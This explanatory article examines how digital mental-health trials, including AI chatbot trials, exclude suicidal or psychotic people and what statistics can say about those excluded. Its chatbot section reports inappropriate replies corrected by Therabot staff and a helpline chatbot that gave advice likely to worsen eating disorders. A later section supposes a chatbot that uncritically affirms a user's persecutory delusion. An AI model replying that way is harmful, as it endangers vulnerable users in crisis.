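# Safety evidence gaps when digital mental-health trials exclude the users most at risk

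## How trials choose participants and why the choice matters for safety

A digital mental-health intervention is an app, website or chatbot meant to treat or support people with psychological problems. Many clinical trials of these products exclude people who are suicidal or psychotic. After release, the same people can usually download the product without any screening. They can also talk to a general-purpose AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they would to a therapist, although nobody built or approved it as a treatment. Trials therefore provide less evidence about these people than about other users, even though they are the most likely to come to harm.

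### What a randomised trial does

A randomised trial assigns people by chance to get a treatment or go without it, then compares the groups. Hlynsson, Mechler and colleagues (2026), in *Anna vs. Judith*, ran one in Sweden with 102 adults who had social anxiety disorder. A computer assigned each of them to one of two AI coaches or to a waiting list with no treatment for the first four weeks. Symptoms fell by 0.79 standard deviations with one coach, 0.72 with the other and 0.54 on the waiting list. Without the waiting list for comparison, both coaches would have looked successful. At the end of treatment, neither was statistically significantly better than waiting, though one was a month later.

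Random assignment matters because people outside a trial choose whether and how much to use a system, so users differ from non-users in ways that also affect their health. If a chatbot's heaviest users are also the most depressed, the chatbot may have made them worse, or depression may have kept them awake and talking to it. A simple comparison of heavy and light users cannot distinguish these explanations. Random assignment can, but only for the people admitted to the trial.

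Eligibility criteria determine who can join a trial. Hlynsson and colleagues admitted Swedish-speaking adults who scored at least 30 on a social-anxiety questionnaire. They excluded people who had severe depression, were already in therapy, had a medication change in the past month, or were at substantial risk of suicide. The suicide-risk rule is there to protect people. Some of the others make the results easier to interpret, since a second therapy would make it harder to tell what caused any improvement.

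Three conditions often appear in such rules. Suicidal ideation means thoughts of suicide. It is passive when a person wishes to be dead and active when they think of killing themselves, with or without a plan or intent. Psychosis is a loss of touch with reality, typically through delusions (fixed false beliefs) or hallucinations. Mania is a period of unusually high energy and abnormally high or irritable mood, often with little sleep, racing thoughts and reckless decisions. It is characteristic of bipolar disorder and can involve psychosis.

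### How researchers screen for risk

The quickest screen for suicide risk is item 9 of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that people fill in themselves. It asks how often in the past two weeks they have had thoughts of being "better off dead" or "of hurting yourself in some way", with answers from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Any answer above 0 can therefore mean a passive wish to be dead, active thoughts of suicide, or an urge to self-harm without any wish to die. The item does not cover plans, intentions or past attempts.

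Answers to item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, are associated with the risk of a suicide attempt. Psychiatric News (2019) reported that among outpatients with psychotic disorders, 0.8% of those who denied such thoughts attempted suicide within 90 days, compared with 3.5% of those who had them nearly every day. These figures also show that some people with psychotic disorders are suicidal, so the two groups overlap. But item 9 is a poor way to sort individuals, because it misses many people who go on to attempt suicide and flags many who don't. In *Risk for Suicide Attempts Assessed Using the Patient Health Questionnaire–9*, 67.9% of the adolescents who attempted suicide within a year had not endorsed the item, and even among those who gave the top answer, only 4.8% had a recorded attempt.

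Item 9 also misses many people whom dedicated suicide questionnaires flag. In *Limitations of screening for depression as a proxy for suicide risk*, 73 of the 116 hospital inpatients flagged by such a questionnaire had not endorsed item 9. Among young people with diabetes, *Suicide Risk Screening in a Diverse Cohort of Youth* found that the item caught 60% of the flagged patients with type 1 and 50% of those with type 2. Part of that shortfall arises because the dedicated questionnaire counts any past attempt, however old. Without the question about past attempts, the figure for type 1 rose to 91.7%, though with a wide margin of error.

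Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2026 screening form) separates what item 9 combines. It has six yes-or-no questions, and the first five range from a wish to be dead to a worked-out plan. A trial team can set its cutoff at any of the six. Hlynsson and colleagues chose a high cutoff, while Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, chose a low one for a trial of app-based therapy for 80 adults with body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

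| Columbia question | A "yes" means | Jaroszewski and colleagues | Hlynsson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead or not to wake up | In | In |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | Out, if in the past month | In |
| 3 | Thinking about how | Out, if in the past month | In, short of a plan |
| 4 | Some intention of acting | Out, if in the past month | Out |
| 5 | Working out the details | Out, if in the past month | Out |
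| 6 | An attempt, or preparation for one | In, if more than 30 days ago | Out, if an attempt in the past three months |

The look-back period matters as much as the question, so two trials that both report excluding suicidal people can have enrolled quite different groups. Another version of the form, Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* for lifetime and recent use, asks about the past month and the worst point in the person's life. In the trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues, the one-month rule excluded 4 of the 107 people screened. A lifetime rule would also have excluded 33 of the 80 participants, who had had active suicidal thoughts at some time.

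Some teams use the two instruments in sequence. In the insomnia trial *Usability, adherence and efficacy of coach-augmented dHealth cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia*, anyone who scored above zero on item 9 was then asked the Columbia questions, and the team excluded and referred those who reported specific intent or recent suicidal behaviour. *A validation study of PHQ-9 suicide item* (2023) compared the two instruments in outpatients with mood disorders and found that only 27.5% of those positive on item 9 were also positive on the Columbia scale. Item 9 also missed about a quarter of the patients who were positive on the Columbia scale, and in a two-step screen these patients would never be asked the Columbia questions.

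Even finer grading of suicidal thoughts misses many of the patients who go on to die by suicide. Columbia University's *Columbia Screen Robustly Predicts Death by Suicide in Swedish ER's* reports that, among more than 18,000 psychiatric emergency patients, those who had thought about a method or gone further had between double and almost four times the odds of dying by suicide. Simpson, Loh and Goans (2021), in *New data on suicide risk assessment in the emergency department*, stressed that in the same Swedish data only about half of the patients who died by suicide within a month had screened positive, even at the best cut-off. Both readings are correct. Patients who screen positive are at higher risk as a group, but a negative screen does not show that a patient is safe.

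Neither instrument covers delusions, voices or manic episodes. Jaroszewski and colleagues had clinicians screen for these with a structured diagnostic interview and excluded anyone who had ever had a bipolar or psychotic disorder. Hlynsson and colleagues list no such exclusion. Researchers who screen only by online form may not know whether they have enrolled people with psychosis.

### One person, two paths

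Ines is a hypothetical 34-year-old who dreads being around people and sleeps badly. On several nights in the past two weeks she has thought of killing herself, but she has no plan and does not intend to act. She would score 1 on item 9 and, on the Columbia scale, answer yes to the first two questions and no to the next three.

In the trial by Jaroszewski and colleagues, a doctoral-level clinician would phone an applicant excluded because of suicidal thoughts within 24 hours, to check that she was safe and refer her to more intensive care if she needed it. If she had enrolled before these thoughts began, the app would ask her every week about thoughts of death and suicide. Once she reported having them several times a week, it would show her emergency numbers and alert a clinician, who would call within a day. If the team could not reach her and feared for her safety, they could call a friend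 or relative she had named when she joined.

In the real trial, 11 participants set off 12 alerts. Clinicians reached participants within hours in every case but one, judged everyone they spoke to at low risk, and recorded no suicide attempts. However, monitoring was incomplete because 27.5% of the scheduled answers about suicidal thoughts were missing.

Other teams watch less closely. Hlynsson and colleagues would have let Ines in, since she had neither intent nor a plan, and they would not have checked her suicide risk again during the four weeks of treatment. They write that safety "relied on the rigorous baseline exclusion of at-risk individuals". Encryption on the participants' own devices kept the conversations private from the researchers too, so oversight of what the coach wrote depended on participants flagging a bad reply. None did. (A psychologist did contact the people whom the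 team had turned away over suicide risk.)

Even after a fast alert, clinicians may not reach the person. Glasner, Michero and Stewart (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, tested a wellness chatbot called Sona with clinicians on call. Any answer above zero on item 9 alerted the clinicians, who first tried to contact the person about 11 minutes later on average. They reached 25 of 81 people in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second, when software also searched the conversations for signs of suicidal thinking.

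On the other path, Ines opens ChatGPT at two in the morning. She hasn't filled in a questionnaire, and no trial team knows about her, so the system has to rely on what she types. If she mentions suicide, it may give her a helpline number and urge her to talk to someone. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a feature, available since May 2026, that also lets her name a friend in advance. Automated monitoring flags a worrying conversation, trained staff review it, ideally in under an hour, and the friend gets a short message that includes none of the chat.

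That safeguard protects only users who have set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) says that its reporter, her editor and several other users they asked had never seen the feature mentioned in the app. NPR estimates that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT. Some tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the death of Sophie Rottenberg, 29, who had told the chatbot about her suicidal thoughts but hidden them from her therapist, parents and best friend.

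If Ines came to harm that night, no trial would record it. Even the team that turned her away would know little about her, because Jaroszewski and colleagues collected no demographic data on the people they excluded, to spare them the burden.

### Effective, safe in the trial, safe in use

The best-known trial of a chatbot built for treatment tested Therabot. It enrolled 106 people with depression, generalised anxiety or an eating disorder, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025). Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that symptoms fell further with Therabot than on a waiting list. This is evidence that Therabot works, but it is not yet evidence about harm, and it does not carry over to other chatbots. Therabot's developers wrote that existing companion chatbots "are not trained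 or evaluated" for clinical-level symptoms. The trial also tested Therabot under staff supervision. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as expressions of suicidal ideation and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*.

A treatment product and a general-purpose chatbot can run on the same underlying model. Both coaches in the Swedish trial ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general-purpose model from Anthropic. Hlynsson and colleagues added a treatment plan, a second AI agent that checked every reply before the participant saw it, and a limit of 75 messages a day. Someone who talks to Claude directly about their fears gets none of these additions, and the trial did not measure how such a conversation would go.

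To learn whether a product harmed the people in a trial, researchers have to record adverse events, which are any harmful occurrences while a participant is enrolled, whether or not the product caused them. An adverse event is serious if it involves death, disability or a hospital stay, or might have done so without preventive action. *The Safety of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (2023), a systematic review, included only studies that addressed safety in some way, yet 8 of the 23 had collected no safety data.

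The same review explains that medical-device regulation treats a product as safe when its expected benefits outweigh the risks that remain after the developer has reduced them as far as possible. The reviewers found that researchers reduced risk mainly by excluding high-risk groups. A judgement of safety reached this way holds only while someone is screening users, and screening usually stops when the product is released. For the six products that the reviewers found on offer to users or patients, a statement of who the product does and does not suit had replaced screening, which left people in crisis to exclude themselves. There was no sign of any continuing safety review.

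Pooling more trials that exclude high-risk users does not fill the gap in safety evidence. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, a meta-analysis, excluded people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders through its own inclusion criteria, so its average effect, however precise, does not describe either group.

Researchers still have reasons to screen for suicide risk. Jaroszewski and colleagues cite reviews in which 60% to 90% of digital depression and anxiety trials had some exclusion for it. They note that lenient criteria can endanger participants and cause an otherwise promising treatment to fail, while strict criteria keep out people who badly need care and produce findings that may not hold outside the trial. Nobody attempted suicide during their own study, although one in ten participants had done so before, which suggests that many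 teams could admit more people. But the study followed only 80 people, who were monitored weekly, and none had reported active suicidal thoughts in the month before joining. The sample therefore included nobody in Ines's condition on the night she opens the chatbot.

People excluded from a trial by its eligibility criteria can still use the product. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to an unsupervised chatbot to measure how many die. This raises the question of what anyone can learn about the excluded group, and how.

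## Reviews of who is excluded from digital mental-health trials

*Exclusion of Participants with Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (Jaroszewski, Arcese and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 212 randomised trials of digital products for depression, anxiety and related disorders, published between 2005 and 2024. Roughly three in four trials excluded people because of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and most of those described the rule too vaguely for a reader to work out whom it excluded. All the products drew on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment in which people practise changing unhelpful thoughts and habits. The review has the same lead author as the body dysmorphic disorder trial described above.

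### Exclusion for suicidal thoughts

Of the 212 trials, 163 (76.9%) had an exclusion rule for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. In 88 of those, just over half, the authors did not state how many applicants they excluded under the rule. In 100 of the 163 (61.3%), the authors left out the measure, the cutoff score for exclusion, or both. The review's other figures imply that in 32 of these 100 trials the authors named no measure, and in the other 68 they named one without a cutoff.

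When a trial doesn't report its exclusion cutoff, readers can miss a large difference in who was eligible. The PHQ-9 was a common choice, used in 49 of the trials. Godinho, Schell and Cunningham, in *Falling between the cracks*, compared two recruitment periods for an online depression trial. In one period the team excluded anyone who scored above 0 on item 9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, and in the other only people who scored above 1. The looser rule yielded twice as many participants. If similar people applied in both periods, as many eligible applicants reported having these thoughts on several days as reported not having them. The two samples did not differ significantly in their demographic or clinical characteristics, although Godinho and colleagues saw some trends.

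Teams also differ in how far back they look for suicidality when excluding people. In their body dysmorphic disorder trial, Jaroszewski and colleagues cite an earlier review of computerised treatments for depression and anxiety. In that review, 70% of trials excluded people for recent suicidal thoughts, such as in the previous two weeks, and nearly 15% for a history of suicidality, such as an earlier attempt.

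Exclusion has not clearly become less common. The 2026 review found it in 80% of trials in 2005–2014 (48 of 60) and 75% in 2015–2024 (115 of 153). With groups of this size, the five-point difference could easily be chance, but the data are also compatible with a real fall of ten points or more. Reporting got worse. Among trials with an exclusion rule, the share with no named measure rose from 8.3% to 24.3%. In response, Jaroszewski and colleagues propose a reporting framework called SAFE.

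The practice continues in trials still under way. *Building evidence on digital psychotherapies for adults living with depression*, from the French research centre CRESS, maps trials registered between 2018 and 2025, including some that had not finished or started. Of these trials, 61.8% excluded people for suicidal ideation. This is lower than the 2026 review's figure, perhaps partly because that review also counted rules about suicidal behaviour.

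Trials of older depression treatments also commonly exclude people for suicide risk. Lorenzo-Luaces, Johns and Keefe (2018), in *The Generalizability of Randomized Controlled Trials of Self-Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, compared 21 trials of online CBT without a therapist with 16 trials of face-to-face therapy and 170 trials of antidepressants. They had expected the online trials to be stricter, because participants in them often have no contact with staff. They found that 62% of the online trials excluded people for suicide risk, compared with 56% of the face-to-face trials and 75% of the antidepressant trials, but these differences were not statistically significant.

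The same exclusion rule has different consequences for antidepressants and self-guided programmes once they are on the market. A patient whom an antidepressant trial would have turned away still needs a prescription, so a doctor has a chance to ask about suicide and follow up. Nobody has that chance when people open a self-guided programme on their own.

Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues also checked whether trials with stricter rules reported better results, as Westen and Morrison had found for face-to-face psychotherapy. On average, participants who used online CBT improved by 0.33 standard deviations more than those in the control groups. This benefit was 0.09 larger in trials that excluded suicidal people, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.36. The interval includes both zero and a difference as large as the average benefit, so the 21 trials could not show whether excluding suicidal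 people affected the results. The comparison was also limited to average symptoms of depression, which can improve even if a few participants come to serious harm.

### Exclusion for psychosis

The online trials excluded people with psychosis less often than the older trials did. Lorenzo-Luaces and colleagues found that 12 of the 21 online trials (57%) excluded people with a psychotic disorder or current psychotic symptoms, compared with 84% of the antidepressant trials and 88% of the face-to-face trials. *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health* (Rennick-Egglestone, 2024) reports a similar figure from a broader count, in which 13 of 23 digital trials (57%) in an international registry screened out people with more serious and enduring mental illness.

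These percentages describe written exclusion rules, and a trial without a rule against psychosis may still have had no participants with psychosis. In *Systematic review of the inclusion of people with psychosis*, Villa, Ehret and Depp tried to count the people with psychosis who had taken part in suicide research, but could not because too few authors reported their participants' diagnoses.

Villa and colleagues reviewed 122 trials, published from 2000 to 2018, in which suicidal thoughts or behaviour was a main outcome. They found that 75 (61.5%) had rules excluding people with psychosis, and that this share did not vary with the year of the study. Only 9% gave a reason. Psychosis is itself a risk factor for suicide, so these rules keep out some of the patients for whom a suicide-prevention treatment would matter most. A suicidal person with schizophrenia is likely to be ineligible for a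 depression app's trial because of both the suicidality and the psychosis, and ineligible for a suicide-prevention trial because of the psychosis.

Bailey, Mühlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical issues and practical barriers in internet-based suicide prevention research*, identified 18 studies of internet-based programmes for people with suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Only three of the studies excluded people because their suicide risk was too high, but nine excluded people with psychosis-related disorders. Even some researchers who had found ways to manage suicide risk therefore excluded people with psychosis.

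### What the chatbot trials recorded

Chatbots that generate replies with a language model arrived late in the period these reviews cover, so it makes more sense to consider their trials individually. The table compares three of them with the trial of the body dysmorphic disorder app, which is not a chatbot but had unusually close monitoring.

| Product | Sample and length | Who could not join | Harm that the team recorded |
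|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults; four weeks of prompted use, then four weeks of optional use | People in treatment for active suicidality, bipolar disorder or active psychosis | 15 staff interventions over safety concerns; 13 corrections of inappropriate replies |
| Woebot, in a generative and a scripted version | 160 adults; two weeks | People with suicidal thoughts and a plan or intent, or an attempt in the past 12 months | No serious or product-related adverse events; software flagged concerning language from about one participant in five |
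| Two Swedish coaches for social anxiety | 102 adults; four weeks | People with severe depression or substantial suicide risk, among others | No participant flagged a bad reply |
| App for body dysmorphic disorder | 80 adults; 12 weeks | People with active suicidal thoughts in the past month, or a bipolar or psychotic disorder at any time | No suicide attempts; 34 participants reported feeling that life was empty or thinking of death or suicide |

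The entry for Therabot comes from the trial's registration, Dartmouth Health's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. The registration excludes people "currently being treated for active suicidality", but it is unclear whether people with active suicidal thoughts who were not in treatment could join. This is a large gap for this sample because Dartmouth reports that almost 75% of the people who used Therabot were receiving neither medication nor any other therapy.

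Whatever the exact exclusion rule was, risk still appeared after screening. National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent summary of the trial, explains that trained staff read Therabot's replies after it had sent them and contacted the participant if a reply was inappropriate. Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, about once for every seven of the 106 people with access to Therabot, though some people may have needed more than one intervention.

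Staff corrected 13 of Therabot's replies, or one for every eight participants. Participants sent an average of 260 messages each, about 27,600 in all, so if Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected about one reply in 2,100. The count by person is more informative for safety, because people in distress may send hundreds of messages and one bad reply at the wrong moment could be enough to do harm.

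The 15 interventions show that a group can pass screening and still, within weeks, include people who need a human to step in. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, drew a similar conclusion in Dartmouth's account, saying that the study team has to be ready to intervene, possibly right away, and that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health. The interventions do not establish that Therabot caused harm. Some participants may have had suicidal thoughts when they joined and not mentioned them, or had thoughts too mild to exclude them. Others may have become suicidal during the trial for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. There is no comparable count for the people on the waiting list, because they had no conversations for staff to read.

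In the body dysmorphic disorder trial, which did not involve a chatbot, 42.5% of participants reported at least once during treatment that life felt empty or that they were thinking of death or suicide, despite the screening by Jaroszewski and colleagues. Most of these participants had only the milder thoughts, but ten had thoughts of suicide or death several times in one week, and 20 reported thoughts that were worse than in the week before the trial. The screening had not sharply separated a safe group from an unsafe one. In the week before joining, 32.5% of the people admitted had had some thought of this kind, compared with 44.4% of those turned away for any reason, a difference that could be due to chance.

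The Woebot trial's reported safety results appear to be the cleanest of the four. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (Campellone, Flom and colleagues, 2025) compared a version of the chatbot that used a language model with a scripted version. The team reviewed all 2,207 passages the model generated and found no breach of their rules, which forbade medical advice, diagnosis, offensive language and answers to off-topic questions. There were no serious adverse events, and the team attributed no adverse events to the product.

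However, the language model never had to answer the most worrying messages. Separate software checked everything participants typed, and when it detected concerning language, it offered them a list of helplines instead of passing the message to the model. This may well be a sensible design, but it means the perfect score doesn't measure how the model would have replied to a suicidal user, which a general-purpose chatbot has to do.

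The software flagged concerning language from about 25% of participants in the generative group and 17% in the scripted group. Its developers had trained it to detect "clear intent to harm themselves or others" or recent action, yet the team had screened out people with suicidal intent no more than two weeks before the flags. Either many of the flags were false alarms or a fair number of people with serious suicidal thoughts had passed the screen. Campellone and colleagues do not report how many flags were correct, so readers cannot tell which. They call the rates consistent across the groups, but the trial was too small to rule out a difference. Woebot's maker funded the trial and employed many of the researchers, which is common for a first trial but is a reason to want another.

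### Exclusion without a rule, and after people have joined

Trials are more selective than their eligibility criteria suggest, because people are also missing from the sample for reasons that no protocol lists. Bailey and colleagues surveyed 15 researchers who had worked on online suicide studies. Some had recruited participants through schools or mental-health services. One said that the people making referrals had applied their own criteria and sent only young people they thought could cope with research. A third of the researchers thought that safety procedures had put off people who wanted to stay anonymous, since a team that may need to send help has to know whom to call. Trials are therefore likely to miss the people who most value being able to use a chatbot without anyone knowing, even when they are eligible.

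Exclusion can also continue after enrolment. Wellness Together Canada was a free, government-funded website offering self-help, peer support, counselling and crisis services, and two million people visited it within about a year of its launch. *Effectiveness of the Wellness Together Canada Portal* (Basnet and Chaiton, 2024) is the protocol for a 26-week trial with 2,000 adults. The only listed exclusion was suicide risk, measured with the PHQ-9. Anyone who failed the screen would see a page saying they were not eligible and thanking them for their time. The protocol mentions no referral at that point.

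People who passed would answer further questionnaires, and the team would withdraw anyone who reported suicidal thoughts at weeks 4, 8, 12, 16, 20 or 24. These withdrawals also affect the results. Suppose 1,000 people use the portal and 1,000 use the comparison website, and 60 portal users and 30 comparison users start to have suicidal thoughts. The team withdraws all 90, so none of them answers the later questionnaires. The remaining portal users could then have average scores as good as those of the remaining comparison users, or better, even though twice as many portal users had become suicidal. A reader could detect the problem only if the team published the number of withdrawals in each group.

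The protocol also does not make clear how the team would learn of participants' suicidal thoughts. The schedule of follow-up questionnaires lists the PHQ-4, a four-question form that covers anxiety and low mood but not suicide. Basnet and Chaiton do not expect adverse events because, they say, the study carries no more than minimal risk. That expectation would be hard to disprove, since the study excludes suicidal people at the start and withdraws participants who become suicidal later.

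The other trials handled the same event differently. The Therabot team intervened. The body dysmorphic disorder team followed up its alerts by phone and withdrew only one person, whose symptoms had worsened and who did not respond to repeated calls and emails. If it had withdrawn everyone who reported suicidal thoughts, it would have lost at least some of the ten people whose progress was most informative about safety.

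### How often researchers report harm

Even when vulnerable people stay in a trial, its published results may not show what happened to them. Gómez Bergin and colleagues (2023) found wide variation in how researchers report adverse events in digital mental-health trials. They suggest this is due to weak reporting processes and uncertainty about what an adverse event looks like when the treatment is software. Rennick-Egglestone reports that about 70% of the 23 registered trials mentioned above had published some statement about how the team would identify adverse events. Only 26% had reported the number of events in their main findings, 26% had examined whether the events were serious, and 17% had examined whether they were related to the product.

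Online trials are likely to under-report adverse events. In an ordinary therapy trial, a participant sees a clinician who can ask whether anything has gone wrong. A participant who only uses an app has to decide that an event counts as harm, find the reporting form and fill it in, perhaps in the week after a suicide attempt. Rennick-Egglestone notes that people in online trials seldom report events unprompted, even when they can. When such a trial records no adverse events, it can therefore be because none occurred or because nobody asked participants about them.

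There has been some progress in assessing safety. None of the nine papers in a 2017 review had assessed safety risks, as Rennick-Egglestone points out, whereas most of the studies in the 2023 safety review described earlier had. But some harm has come to light only after release. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had to remove a chatbot from its helpline service when the chatbot began to give advice that could make an eating disorder worse, such as eating fewer calories.

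Exclusion and poor reporting reinforce each other. A team that has excluded everyone at high risk expects few serious events, so it has less reason to build a system for finding them. Later researchers who want to admit people at higher risk then find very little evidence on what tends to go wrong. Jaroszewski and colleagues argue that because few authors report how often suicidal thoughts and behaviour occur during a trial, others have no good basis for deciding which exclusions are necessary.

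### Whether the reasons for exclusion hold up

Rennick-Egglestone considers it ethically appropriate to test a new product first on a restricted sample, to see whether it works at all and causes no obvious harm. Larger trials before wide release should then include the full range of people who will use the product. If researchers followed that sequence, exclusion would probably have become less common as online CBT matured, but the 2026 review found no clear decline over two decades.

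The flat trend is weaker evidence of habit than it seems, because new products appear each year and a trial from 2023 may be the first test of something that did not exist in 2020. Showing that a precaution has outlived its purpose would require following individual products from their first trial to their last. The Wellness Together Canada protocol comes closer to showing this. Two million people had already visited the portal, so novelty cannot explain the trial's exclusions. The portal also offered crisis services, so its intended users included some of the people the trial excluded. Novelty also cannot explain why recent trials are more likely to omit which measure they used, since a team that had thought hard about its threshold would presumably report it.

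Duty of care is a more serious reason. Once researchers ask about suicide, they have to help the people they find to be at risk. Two of the 15 researchers whom Bailey and colleagues surveyed feared that a participant might die during a study, and one raised the case of a suicidal person randomly assigned to a waiting list. Exclusion protects the study from such a death but leaves the person in as much danger as before. The duty of care is therefore a strong argument for phoning people who fail the screen, as the body dysmorphic disorder team did, and a weaker one for turning them away. The argument for exclusion is strongest when the product itself might make someone worse. One researcher in the survey objected that ethics committees forget that "people are accessing suicide related websites anyway", and that a study gives them more support than they would otherwise have. That objection holds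 for a self-help course with a good record, but with a new chatbot whose replies nobody can fully predict, the extra support may not outweigh the extra risk.

Distance makes the duty harder to carry out. More than half of the researchers in the survey mentioned the difficulty of managing risk online. In a clinic, staff can stay with a suicidal person until help arrives. A remote team has a phone number, which may be false, and a questionnaire, on which people may understate their thoughts to avoid a call. The problem remains as the product matures, and the low contact rates in the trial of the Sona chatbot suggest that it is not trivial. It is probably the best reason for excluding people who have a plan and intend to act, but it is a much weaker reason for excluding anyone who scores above 0 on item 9.

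Closer monitoring can also make a trial's results less valid. Nearly half of the researchers thought that their safety procedures acted as a treatment. If a psychologist phones every distressed participant in both groups, the control group improves too, and the product's own effect becomes harder to detect. Of the 15 researchers, 11 believed that safety measures had reduced the validity of their studies. Heavy supervision of at-risk participants can therefore make a trial safer than ordinary use of the product but less informative about that use.

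Ethics boards and liability come up often, but the evidence about them is thin. Seven of the 15 researchers in Bailey and colleagues' sample had had trouble getting ethical approval, and six said their views differed from those of the boards, which they found too cautious or poorly informed about suicide research. The study did not survey any board members. The researchers' studies had mostly gone ahead, so the sample would miss anyone who was refused approval or never applied because they expected refusal. However, some researchers said the review process had made them more confident about handling risk, and several advised others to talk to the board before the design is fixed. None of the 15 had seen an adverse event that they attributed to their programme, which is mildly reassuring but depends on their own judgement of the cause.

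Liability gives research teams a reason to exclude people that has little to do with those people's welfare. If a participant dies, the researchers may have to answer to the board, the university, the family and perhaps a court, but they will probably never hear about someone they turned away who dies after using the same product at home. A board that looks only at what happens inside the study will miss the risk to people outside it. Over many trials, this could sustain the practice of exclusion even where no individual researcher thinks it wise.

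Researchers have said least about psychosis, and the few reasons they give support narrower exclusions than those commonly used. *The effect of a therapeutic smartphone application on suicidal ideation*, a trial for suicidal Australians aged 18 to 25, excluded anyone who had ever been diagnosed with psychosis or bipolar disorder, so that the team could manage participation safely. *Adherence and efficacy outcomes in young Australians with suicidal ideation*, a similar trial, excluded only people who had received such a diagnosis in the past 30 days, on the grounds that their treatment was unlikely to be stable yet. That reason supports the 30-day rule, but it would not justify excluding someone who has been well since a single psychotic episode six years ago, as the first trial's rule would.

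## What statistics allow us to infer about people no trial observed

When a trial excludes people who are suicidal or psychotic, researchers can only infer the product's effect on them from its effect on other people. An effect is transportable if measuring it in one population allows a valid inference about another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, describe transportability as a "license" to transfer an experimental result to a population that researchers can only observe.

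### Carrying a result to a new population

In their simplest example, someone wants to apply the results of a Los Angeles trial to New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, the analyst can multiply the effect at each age by the share of New Yorkers who are that age, then add up the results. Suppose an app lowers a symptom score by 4 points in people under 30 and by 2 points in people 30 and over. In a trial where 80% of participants are under 30, the average reduction is 3.6 points. If only half of the app's users are under 30, the average reduction among users is 3.0 points.

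Whether this correction is right depends on what causes the difference between the populations. Pearl and Bareinboim give an example in which researchers recorded language skills, which improve with age, but not age itself. The result needs correcting if New Yorkers have better language skills because they are older, but not if they are the same age and learn faster. The recorded data could look identical in both cases.

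Item 9 of the PHQ-9, which asks about thoughts of death or self-harm, has a similar weakness, because a person who wants a place in a trial has a reason to answer 0. That person and someone with nothing at stake may therefore have the same score but differ in how suicidal they are, and an analyst who matches them on the score would wrongly treat them as alike.

Cole and Stuart proposed another method in 2010, which *Generalizing Evidence from Randomized Trials* describes. The analyst estimates the probability that a person with given characteristics would enter the trial, then weights each participant by the inverse of that probability. A participant counts as four people if one in four similar users would enter, and as a hundred if one in a hundred would.

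Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population*, set out five conditions for such methods. A well-run randomised trial normally meets two of them by design, since its groups are comparable and everyone in it could have received either treatment. The other three concern the step from the trial to the outside world:

- Taking part must not affect outcomes except through the treatment itself.
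- Participants and non-participants with the same recorded characteristics must, on average, have the same outcomes under the same treatment.
- Every relevant kind of person in the new population must have had some chance of entering the trial. This condition is called positivity.

The first condition is doubtful for closely supervised trials, such as the trial of the body dysmorphic disorder app, because ordinary users get no weekly checks or phone calls. Dahabreh and colleagues call the second condition "strong and untestable", because nobody observes how the non-participants would have fared in the trial.

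Researchers used data from a heart surgery trial to estimate how surgery would affect eligible patients who had declined random assignment. Of 2,099 eligible patients, 780 had agreed to it. Among participants with complete records, surgery lowered the ten-year risk of death by an estimated 3.0 percentage points. The estimated reductions for patients who had declined ranged from 1.3 to 1.9 points, but the margins of error for all of these figures included zero. The researchers could make the estimates because everyone who declined had been eligible for the trial.

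### When the chance of entering is zero

People in an excluded group have zero chance of entering the trial. Weighting the results to represent them would require dividing by that zero, and the trial has no participants from the group to weight. A larger trial with the same exclusion rules would not help.

Whether positivity holds depends on each trial's entry rules. For someone like Ines, who has suicidal thoughts but no plan or intent, it could hold in the Swedish trial of social-anxiety coaches but not in the body dysmorphic disorder trial. Only the Swedish trial could therefore include people like her, whom an analyst might then weight more heavily.

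According to Dahabreh and colleagues, trial results can be extended to people the trial excluded if the characteristic that excluded them has no bearing on the outcome once the analyst has accounted for everything else. For example, a trial might admit only people from one region, although region makes no difference to how they respond. But if every characteristic in the eligibility criteria matters to the outcome, the results can be extended only to people who would have been eligible. It is hard to argue that suicidal thoughts or delusions have no bearing on how a mental-health chatbot affects someone.

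### Why the same reply can help one person and harm another

An effect modifier is a characteristic that changes the size or direction of an effect. Suppose a chatbot tends to accept what users tell it and respond with sympathy. A man who worries that his colleagues dislike him may feel calmer after reading that his fear is understandable and that he should trust his feelings. A man with a delusion that his colleagues are poisoning him may take the same reply as confirmation. A trial that admitted only people like the first man could find a real benefit but could not detect the harm to people like the second.

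Effects can also differ in size without changing direction. If a product halves everyone's risk of a suicide attempt, it lowers a 2% risk by one percentage point and a 20% risk by ten. Excluding high-risk people can therefore hide a large benefit as well as a harm. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) cites earlier research in which the bias from a selective sample was substantial and could exceed the bias from flaws within a study.

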